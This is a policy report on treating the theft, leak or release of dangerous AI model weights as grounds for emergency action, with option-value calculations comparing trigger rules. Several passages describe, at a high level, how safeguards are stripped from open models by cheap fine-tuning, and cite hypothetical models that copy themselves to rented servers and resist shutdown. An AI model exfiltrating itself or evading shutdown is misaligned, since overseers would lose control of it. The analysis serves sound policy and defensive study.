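# Theft, leakage or open release of dangerous AI model weights as grounds for declaring an emergency

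## What would it mean to treat the spread of model weights as an emergency?

An AI model that answers questions in a chat window or writes software on its own is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs, so the weights end up holding nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

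Some models may have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Governments and research groups are working out how a state should respond to such a model in a crisis, including which event should trigger the response. The trigger could be a test that reveals the capability, the loss of control over the weights, or an actual injury. Loss of the weights is a difficult case because nobody has been harmed on the day it happens, but copies now exist that nobody can reliably recall.

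### Hosted and downloaded models

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Someone who obtains a copy can therefore use the model without the expensive and conspicuous process of training it.

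Many leading models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay with the developer and users send requests to the developer's computers over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, send a fix to every user at once, or stop answering altogether. A developer can shut off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shut-off late the same day.

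The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download. (The term is narrower than "open source", which normally implies that the training code and data are public too.) People who download the model can run it on their own machines, without sending requests through the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of such models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability either to withdraw access or to monitor use. A website that hosts the file can take it down, but copies that people have already downloaded remain.

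The spread of weights also weakens safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights themselves, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who has them could remove it and pass on an unconstrained version.

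### How weights get out

Proliferation is the spread of weights to holders whom neither the developer nor the government controls. It can come about in four ways.

- **Theft:** someone with no right to the weights takes a copy, whether an outside intruder or an employee who abuses a position inside the company.
- **Leak:** the weights reach outsiders through a person or organisation that held them legitimately, by carelessness or in breach of the terms of access.
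- **Open release:** the developer publishes the weights on purpose.
- **Exfiltration by the model itself:** exfiltration is any unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems, and a model that can operate computers might do the copying. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, take as a planning example an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers.

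Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported on 10 November that Fireworks AI, a US company that holds models and data for its customers, had confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' incomplete weights. The incident is a borderline case of theft, because weights can be accessed without being copied and an incomplete set may not run.

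Distillation falls outside the definition, although people sometimes call it theft. In distillation, someone sends a hosted model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The second model may itself be dangerous, but the original weights stay with the developer, who can still close the accounts used to ask the questions.

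### One model, three triggers

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers discover in March that its hosted model can plan and execute most of the steps of an attack on an electricity grid. In May somebody copies the weights. In August a criminal group uses the copy to break into a grid operator's network. In September the power fails across a region and hospital patients die.

In March the government knows that the ability exists, provided the developer has reported it or the government's own testers have found it. It does not know whether anyone will use the ability for harm. Its options are about as wide as they will ever be, because it is dealing with one company and one set of machines. It can ask for more tests, better security or stronger safeguards, or order the company to suspend the model, and it can reverse any of these later. A capability trigger is a rule that permits emergency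 action at this point, on the test result alone. Barnett would rather have governments act before anyone trains such a model. Ordinary training already scatters many copies of the weights across chips and saved checkpoints, and no one can yet prove to a rival state that all of them are gone.

By May the situation is worse, and the government may not know it. If it learns of the copying, it can combine this with the March test and conclude that unknown people have a tool for attacking the grid, possibly without safeguards. Suspending the hosted version would now take the model away from paying customers but leave the thief's copy running. The government's other options depend on who has the weights. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from spreading them further, though confirming that no other copy exists would be extremely hard. After thousands of public downloads,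 stopping further spread would no longer be possible. The government can also warn grid operators, who have three months to prepare but do not know it. A proliferation trigger permits emergency action at this point, when control over a dangerous model's weights has been lost but before any harm occurs.

In August, nobody has all the information. The developer cannot see the misuse, because the copy runs on someone else's computers. The grid operator sees an intruder but has no particular reason to think of a model stolen in May. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists this division of information as one of three conditions that together justify escalating an incident before harm occurs. The other two are a narrow window for intervention and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm if nobody acts. At this stage the government can help the operator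 find the intruders and disconnect the affected machines, which is ordinary cyber defence.

A harm trigger requires actual death, injury or damage, so on a strict reading it does not apply until September. The government then has proof that the danger was real, although it may still have to establish which model the attackers used. It can restore power, pursue the group and try to prevent a second attack with the same copy, but it cannot get the copy back by giving orders to the developer.

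Real events may not follow this order. A developer may publish weights before anyone has tested them properly. Criminals may also misuse a hosted model whose weights are secure, in which case cutting off access still works. Even if a rule makes the copying its trigger, a government can act only once it discovers the copying, which in the example could easily be after the blackout.

### Reporting, investigating and ordering

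People who agree that a theft of weights should "trigger a response" may have very different responses in mind, and much of the disagreement about triggers comes from failing to distinguish between those responses.

The mildest response is a duty to report the event to an authority, which does not by itself permit emergency action. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An investigation goes further by letting officials demand records, question staff or examine the model. An emergency order is a binding instruction that a government issues quickly under special powers, for instance to suspend a model. Formally declaring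 a national emergency gives the government powers it does not otherwise have, and these may affect people who had nothing to do with the loss of the weights.

A government can sometimes issue an order without an emergency declaration or a theft. The June directive to Anthropic came through export controls, and the company understood that the government was concerned about a newly discovered bypass method, with no mention of missing weights.

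*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) separates reporting an incident from responding to it. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. A theft of weights would count if the argument relied on the weights being secure, even if nobody had been harmed. Only the notification would be automatic. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and it would have separate powers to investigate the cause and to require better security afterwards.

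A government could have the first of these without the others. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the UK government lacked the powers needed to intervene in an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues argue more generally that a reporting duty presumes a recipient who can work out who is responsible, contain the problem and repair the damage. For their self-copying model, a government would need to settle who would detect the escape, which agency would handle it, and what law would let it compel a cloud company to shut the machines down.

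The distinction also affects how far a precedent reaches. Gomez and colleagues propose a framework in which exfiltration of weights calls for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must notify any occurrence of smallpox, however few the cases. That is a good argument for early reporting but a weaker one for early orders, because the smallpox rule obliges a country to tell others, and "escalate" in the framework means that the incident needs international coordination. A notification does little harm if it turns out to be a false alarm, whereas an order may shut down a business or take a useful tool away from people who have done nothing wrong. It is therefore consistent to want a report within a day of any theft and to reserve a declared emergency for actual damage.

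### The question and its two difficulties

The question is whether losing control of a dangerous model's weights is sufficient grounds for emergency action even if nobody has been harmed. "Emergency action" here means orders or a declaration, since reports and investigations need much less justification. "Sufficient" means that a government could still act on other grounds. The question must be limited to dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Hugging Face, a central public repository for open models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. Their developers cannot recall any of them, so a rule based only on loss of control would make each one an emergency.

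Declaring an emergency once weights have spread may be too late. The usual reason for acting before harm occurs is option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known, but copying the weights removes the most useful choices. Barnett adds that points of no return are not clearly marked, so governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it, and that weights may already have left a company before anyone starts watching for this.

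A theft of model weights may also come too early to prove danger. The thief may want a commercial advantage, or may lack the skill to mount an attack. The stolen model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing models, tools and information, may also be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model performed only 1.2 percentage points worse than the company's leading closed model on a measure of biological risk, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. On that measure, someone who stole the closed model would have gained little over someone who downloaded an open one. Özcan and colleagues are right that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, but a government that issues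 an emergency order will still have to say what its evidence of danger is.

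## Once weights are out, what can still be undone?

The case for acting before anyone is hurt rests largely on the claim that the spread of weights is irreversible. This may mean that nobody can get the copies back, that nobody can stop the holders from running them, or that the world will be in danger for as long as the copies exist. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal, and the answer also depends on whether a lone thief has the weights or anyone can download them.

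### Copying, running and deleting

A thief who copies model weights leaves the developer's file untouched, so seizing the thief's disk undoes the theft only if it holds the only stolen copy. Making another costs almost nothing. Barnett's figure of about one terabyte for the top open models is now a little low for the largest of them. A user who installed Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, reported its size as 1.56 terabytes on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. Sending a file of that size over a one-gigabit internet connection takes about three and a half hours.

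Kimi K3 is harder to run than to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model ever released. The article reports that few organisations could run it at scale, because all 2.8 trillion of its parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) take up memory even though each query uses only a fraction of them.

Running a model on a small scale takes much less hardware. The user at Hugging Face needed 16 Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, whereas training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips. The model was ready about 13 minutes after startup and then produced around 147 tokens (word fragments) a second across 54 simultaneous requests. A newer kind of server can run the model with eight chips, and *Kimi K3*, a guide to the model from the rental company Vast.ai, advertises such machines for rent on demand. Hardware therefore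 limits how much work a holder can get out of a stolen model more than whether the holder can use it at all. Handling 54 requests at once would be far too little for a fraud that involved conversations with millions of people, but it might be plenty for planning one attack on an electricity grid.

Deleting a copy is easy, but proving to others that no copy remains is an unsolved problem. Barnett thinks even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process would not prove this. Someone could still work out the weights from physical traces the chips give off, and the developer is better placed to do this than any outsider.

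Barnett asks for proof that would satisfy a rival government with good reason to be suspicious. Police investigating a burglary need less, and can examine the thief's devices, read the network logs and conclude that a second copy is unlikely. That may be enough to close a case, but a government that relied on it would be accepting some chance that the weights are still in circulation.

### Why safeguards do not come with the file

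Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw a flawed version from everyone who has it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the company could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but it cannot make holders install it, and those who want the flaw have a reason to keep the old version.

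Copied weights keep their refusal training, but removing it takes little work. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a small set of examples, in this case ones where the model complies with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Even safeguards that withstand thousands of training steps may last only a few minutes and cost the attacker tens of dollars to remove. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, likewise describes removing safeguards from open models as quick and cheap.

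Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start may be more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small language models to be ignorant of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Their best model needed more than 20 times as much text as a model whose developers had only removed medical documents from the training data. This advantage grew with model size.

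But the largest model they tested had about one billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The attack became harder but still succeeded with about two million tokens, roughly the text of fifteen or twenty books. Results like this also warrant some caution, because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the resistance reported for an earlier set of models could largely disappear after a change to the weights that took little effort and left the models' behaviour as it was.

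Safeguards that rely on a model lacking dangerous knowledge have another weakness, because the model can get that knowledge from documents. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment where a model without knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. A developer could watch for such requests on a model it hosts, but not on a copy someone has downloaded.

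Some researchers have proposed tying a model to particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless on other machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts both this idea and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes in its lowest category of technical readiness, for measures that lack even working prototypes. For now, a government should assume that a capable holder can draw out every capability a model gained in training.

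This is likely to be worse for a stolen model than for a published one. A developer that plans to publish can filter the training data and test what happens when someone tampers with the weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A developer that plans to keep its weights private may rely on its servers for protection and do neither. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could carry risks similar to those of open models "but potentially without any of the mitigations". They also note that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could study that model directly, so the theft could weaken the safeguards on the version the developer still controls.

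### Who holds the copies

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Barnett rates states' refusal to accept international inspections as reversible, and losing track of AI chips as difficult to reverse. The release of catastrophically dangerous models has the worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse, and Barnett discusses covert exfiltration under the same heading as publication.

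These ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours restraining AI development. The category is also broad, including models that could not cause a catastrophe themselves but could help build a model that would, and models that someone could modify to make them dangerous.

Barnett gives the same "almost impossible" rating to developing such a model, even before any copy has left the developer, but for a different reason. With an unreleased model, the difficulty is convincing other countries that it is gone. The developer can still refuse to run it, and the government can still post inspectors at the data centre. After a public release, nobody can withhold the model. A single rating for both cases leaves out most of what a government would want to know on the day of a theft, which is who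 has the weights and what is stopping them from using or sharing them.

The loss is most likely to be reversible when the developer catches an intruder in the act. Sending the weights of a very large model can take hours, so stopping the transfer partway through may leave the intruder with an incomplete and possibly useless set. Even after a full transfer, investigators may have only one rented server to freeze and one person to question. A lone intruder probably does not own suitable machines, and renting them creates an account and a payment that investigators can trace. Police may therefore be able to recover the weights much as they recover stolen goods, although nobody could certify that the loss had been undone. Much depends on how well the developer recorded what left its network and how long the copy existed before anyone looked for it.

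A foreign state that steals the weights has chips and engineers, and outside police cannot reach its premises. Nobody could verify a promise to delete the weights. The state can also train the model further, so losing the developer's updates would matter little. The remaining restraint is its own interest in secrecy, since sharing copies would give up its advantage and reveal the theft. The same concern may keep it from using the model conspicuously. It is reasonable to expect the weights to stay in one place for some time, but not to count on it, because states arm proxies and their own secrets leak. If the state already has a model of similar ability, the theft may change little.

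For a small criminal group, skill matters more. The person who ran Kimi K3 on two servers had a published recipe and software that other developers had already adapted to the model, but still had to repair two faults in the set-up and abandon another program that could not load the model properly. A thief would lack that help, and someone who steals an unpublished model with an unusual design may have to steal or rewrite the software that runs it. The group would also be stuck with the version it took, though one comparison suggests that this is a modest handicap. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further training, scored 3.5 points higher than the original.

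Criminals have less reason than a state to keep the weights secret, because they can sell copies. Each sale adds another holder the police have to find. Speed probably matters most in this case, since Barnett's hope of stopping further spread depends on there being few holders. A month later, the criminals may have a dozen customers in several countries, and arresting the sellers would do little about the copies already sold.

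Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights from a public site, most of these limits no longer apply. Taking the file off websites mainly hinders casual wrongdoers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Skill is less of an obstacle because holders help one another, as the Kimi K3 user did by posting the scripts along with the report. The developer's later versions may be public too. The one advantage is that defenders can also study the file, which they cannot do with a copy that a foreign intelligence service keeps secret.

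Some copies may one day have no human holder. Barnett considers a future model that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Such a model might not be dangerous, but a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to stop. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

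### Permanent copies, changing danger

The danger may not last as long as the copies do. A model stolen in 2026 will still run in 2036, but by then the world will have had ten years to prepare for it.

The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. Before the release of Kimi K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave the model initial access. Everyone who has the weights will keep the ability the test measured, but defenders can reduce the number of real networks that are as easy to attack as the simulated one.

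Once weights are out, defenders can still limit the harm the model can do, partly by using AI themselves. A software flaw is useful to an attacker until the people who run the software install a fix, and defenders can search their own systems for flaws with the same model or a better one. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for previously unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Organisations can also limit the damage from a successful break-in by dividing their networks into sections and keeping backups offline. As defenders take these steps, an old model becomes much less useful for attacks, whoever has it.

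The decline depends on somebody writing each repair and somebody else installing it, which may take years for the old equipment in a hospital or a power station. It is also incomplete, because a model that writes convincing letters to employees exploits a weakness that no software update removes. The most dangerous period comes at the start. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's leading cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. If a theft goes unnoticed, that time could run out before defenders know they have it.

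Holders can also improve their copies by fine-tuning them for a particular purpose or using more computing power on each problem. Casper and colleagues note that simple changes of this kind can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities. The developer's test results at the time of the theft may therefore understate what the copy can do a year later. The danger falls only if defences improve faster than the holders' methods.

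Better models released after a theft do not by themselves make the public safer. Suppose someone steals the weights of the best hosted model, and a year later anyone can download an equally capable open model. The stolen copy then poses almost no marginal risk, because a criminal no longer needs it. But the public is no safer, because everyone with the hardware can now do what the thief could. Newer models reduce the danger only where defenders use them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that each release in a series can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total rises substantially.

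There is less reason to expect the danger from biological weapons to fade. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers the same week. Protecting people from a new pathogen may require developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine or drug, and everyone remains vulnerable in the meantime. Instructions for making a pathogen also do not go out of date when a newer model appears. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. A single successful biological attack could also do far more damage than most computer break-ins.

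Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in cyberspace, because building a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a computer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. These checks work the same way whether the customer's advice came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook. Governments can also stockpile medicines and set up early detection of outbreaks, and AI may speed up the development of treatments. The danger from a given set of weights could therefore fall in biology too, but only as fast as laboratories and public health systems can act.

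Models may be harder to contain in biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights. A general model that could guide a novice through laboratory work might be dangerous partly because it could also operate these specialised models, which many people already have on their machines. A government that lost control of a general model like this would have to plan for its misuse until screening, detection and treatments covered whatever it could help someone make, and nobody knows how many years that would take.

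## Does losing future options justify acting before anyone is harmed?

A government that loses track of a dangerous model's weights has to decide what to do before it knows who has them or how much harm they can do. Economists have studied decisions of this kind since the 1970s, mostly about land and factories, and their results support acting before an irreversible step. A proliferation trigger applies after that step, once the weights have been taken or released. The results therefore don't directly support acting on the trigger, even though acting may look safer because the government can withdraw an order later and nobody can withdraw the copies.

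### Where option value comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving and developing a natural area. In its example, as described in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They do not yet know how much either use will be worth, but expect to know more later. If they keep the forest, they can still log it once they know more, but if they log it now, the information will come too late to help. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an estimate of the benefits of logging should account for "the loss of options it entails".

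Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A common way to assess such a plan is to replace every uncertain value with its average and treat the averages as certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the decision maker has no particular dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having used it, as generations of analysts have.

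Fisher shows what the shortcut misses with a model of two periods. Someone decides today whether to develop a piece of land and, if it is still undeveloped, decides again after learning what each use is worth. Let D be the later benefit of a developed site and P the later benefit of a preserved one, both unknown today, and let E stand for the average over everything the decision maker might learn. If the land stays undeveloped today, its option value is

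E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The left-hand term is the average result of learning first and then choosing the better use, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing the use that looks better on average today. Learning first is never worse on average, because a person can ignore what they learn. The OECD defines the same quantity as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

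Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory cannot get its money back if the price of the product then falls. By investing today, it gives up the chance to wait for news about the price, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. Fisher points out that in each of the theories, the chance to postpone a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting, and the information has value only if they are still free to choose.

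### Publish now or test first?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. (The numbers here and in the later comparison of triggers are invented.) Publishing is worth 100 to society if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. On average, publishing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Never publishing is worth 0, so an analyst who looked only at the averages would recommend publishing.

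The developer could also test the model first. Suppose testing shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. The developer then publishes a safe model for a gain of 80, or withholds a dangerous one and gains nothing. Testing first is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 on average. Compared with publishing now, it loses 19 in expected benefits because of the delay but avoids an expected loss of 50, so it is better by 31.

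With a perfect test, testing first is better if the delay removes less than about 53% of the benefit. If the delay removes a fifth of the benefit, testing first is still better as long as the test catches more than about 38% of dangerous models.

Economists could put the option value in this example at either 31 or 50. Dixit and Pindyck define it as the developer's gain from being able to postpone the decision, which is 31. Arrow and Fisher define it as how much more waiting is worth with learning than without. That difference is 50, because waiting and then publishing without a test would be worth only 26. The two measures agree only when waiting would be the better choice even without new information, although Fisher presents them as equivalent.

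The argument for waiting depends on irreversibility as well as danger. Suppose the developer hosts the same model, earns the same benefit, and can shut it off after a dangerous model has done a tenth of the damage. Launching it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, which is better than testing first. The chance that the model is dangerous is still 5%, but the developer can now prevent most of the damage by shutting it off.

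Testing also has to reveal what the developer needs to know, and some facts about an AI model, such as what criminals will try to do with it, may emerge only through use. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not development went ahead. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies learning by waiting and learning by doing together. It recommends a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in, because going slowly at the start keeps open the option of halting later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) likewise finds that when society can learn about the risks over time, gradual adoption is best, typically slow at first and faster later.

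A developer can release a hosted model gradually, starting with a few testers and stopping at any point. Publishing the weights skips the intermediate steps, which makes it close to the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed. This similarity helps anyone applying their result, because *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes it as unresolved whether the irreversibility effect holds for other kinds of benefit.

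Holding back is not always right. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight. In their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, and continued development had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

### What is left after the weights spread

Sunstein quotes three conditions for option value from a later paper by Fisher: future costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty may shrink with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The reversible alternatives then have extra value. Keeping the weights secure is one of them until a theft occurs. Afterward, the government is still uncertain and will still learn more, but it can no longer choose an outcome in which the stolen copies don't exist.

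In Fisher's model, too, later information adds nothing to the expected value of developing the land in the first period, because the owner has no decision left to change. In the release example, the advantage of 31 is available only to a developer that has not yet published, so a government whose emergency powers begin on the day of publication cannot recover any of it.

This is a problem for anyone who defends a proliferation trigger by pointing to irreversibility. Irreversibility is a better argument for earlier measures, such as security requirements, testing before release or a capability trigger. Barnett mostly recommends measures of this kind, with governments tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little today and stresses that they would not halt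 AI development. Richard Posner, an American judge quoted by Sunstein, similarly described modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as "purchasing an option" to slow global warming later at a lower cost.

The case for acting after a theft must rest on what the government can still change. It may be able to limit how many parties hold the weights. If only one thief has them, they have not yet spread to thousands of copies, which would also be irreversible. Keeping the chance to prevent that spread therefore has some option value. That chance may last only days, and it no longer exists after a public release.

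The government can also prepare defences before anyone misuses the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a separate reason for restraint, because time allows institutions, safety research and vaccines to catch up. Preparation can be worthwhile even if the government learns nothing more about the thief. But its value is the harm it prevents minus what it costs, so the government needs an estimate of the danger, and it can't get one from the fact that the copies are permanent.

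A proliferation trigger might also do some good before a theft, because a developer that expects a suspension after any theft has a reason to spend more on security. But the threat may not be credible. Suspending the hosted version would not stop the thief, so a government might reasonably decide against it. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the regulator still has reason to carry it out when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their adjustable cap is the only time-consistent policy among those that protect equally well against the worst case. A suspension that punishes a developer for losing its weights may well not be time-consistent. A fine would create a similar incentive without taking the model away from anyone, and it would not need emergency powers.

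### Comparing the three triggers

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. The chance that the weights spread is 0.2, and if they do, the chance that a catastrophe follows is 0.1. The government acts at most once, under one of three rules.

- Acting on capability costs 30 and prevents the spread. The government always pays, so the expected cost is 30.
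- Acting after spread costs 40 and halves the loss from a catastrophe. The expected cost is 0.2 × (40 + 0.1 × 500) = 18.
- Acting after harm costs 40 and cuts the loss by a tenth. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × (40 + 900) = 18.8.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20. Acting after spread is the best rule, but it reduces that loss by only 2, and acting on capability increases it. Small changes to the numbers can change this ranking.

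| Change to the example | Acting on capability | Acting after spread | Acting after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 18 | 18.8 |
| Acting after spread cuts the loss by a fifth, not half | 30 | 24 | 18.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe after spread is 0.05, not 0.1 | 30 | 13 | 9.4 |
| Chance of spread is 0.4, not 0.2 | 30 | 36 | 37.6 |
| Catastrophe costs 3,000, not 1,000 | 30 | 38 | 54.8 |

If acting after the weights spread cuts the loss by only a fifth, waiting for harm is better. This may be the realistic assumption for a public release, when preparation is the only option left. With the other numbers unchanged, acting after the weights spread has to prevent at least 46% of the loss to be better than waiting. Waiting is also better if the chance of catastrophe after they spread is below about 9%, perhaps because the thief lacks skill or because equally capable models are already public.

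Higher stakes favour acting sooner. Acting on capability is the best of the three rules once the chance of spread exceeds one third or the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 2,200. If that loss would be less than 900, waiting for harm is better than acting after spread. A proliferation trigger is therefore the best rule only in a middle range, where the danger is too small to justify acting on a test result but large enough to justify acting before anyone is hurt.

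The general condition needs a few symbols. Let q be the chance that the weights spread, r the chance that spread leads to a catastrophe, and L the loss from a catastrophe. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of acting on capability, after spread and after harm. Finally, let a be the share of the loss that action after spread prevents, and b the share that action after harm prevents. Acting after spread is better than waiting for harm if

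c₂ < r × [c₃ + (a − b) × L].

Acting after spread must cost less than the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by what early action would save if one occurred. That saving is the cost of the later response, which the government avoids, plus the additional loss that early action prevents. In the original example, the left side of the inequality is 40 and the right side is 44. The chance of spread does not appear because neither rule costs anything until the weights have spread.

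Acting after spread is also better than acting on capability if

q × [c₂ + r × (1 − a) × L] < c₁.

The left side is the probability that the weights spread, multiplied by the total loss the government then expects, including the part of the catastrophe it fails to prevent. This must be less than the loss from acting on capability, which the government incurs even if the weights would never have spread.

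The comparison assumes that the government learns of the spread immediately and cannot take one step after a theft and another after an attack. It also puts deaths, money and lost liberties on a single scale. Such a scale cannot capture a second meaning of irreversibility that Sunstein describes, in which a loss differs in kind from other losses, as the extinction of a species differs from a loss of money. People who disagree about the right trigger can still use the formulas to see which quantities they need to estimate from past leaks.

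*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the loss from wrongly blocking an AI system with the loss from wrongly allowing it. Blocking is best when the loss from wrongful blocking is relatively small, and allowing is best when it is relatively large. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, although this middle range disappears if regulators cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones at all. Kaivanto's example of waiting and monitoring is the regulatory sandbox, a trial whose limited duration and scale keep mistakes small while regulators learn. These limits can be placed on a hosted model but not on stolen weights, so a government that waits for the weights to spread cannot rely on them to keep mistakes small.

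### Irreversible costs on both sides

Emergency action can also have effects that outlast it. Researchers who lose access to a model for six months cannot recover that time, and patients may receive a treatment later as a result. Officials who have used an emergency power once may find it easier to use again. Sunstein objects more generally that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear energy, which has lasting risks of its own, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. In an earlier article, Sunstein (2003) called the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely, "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

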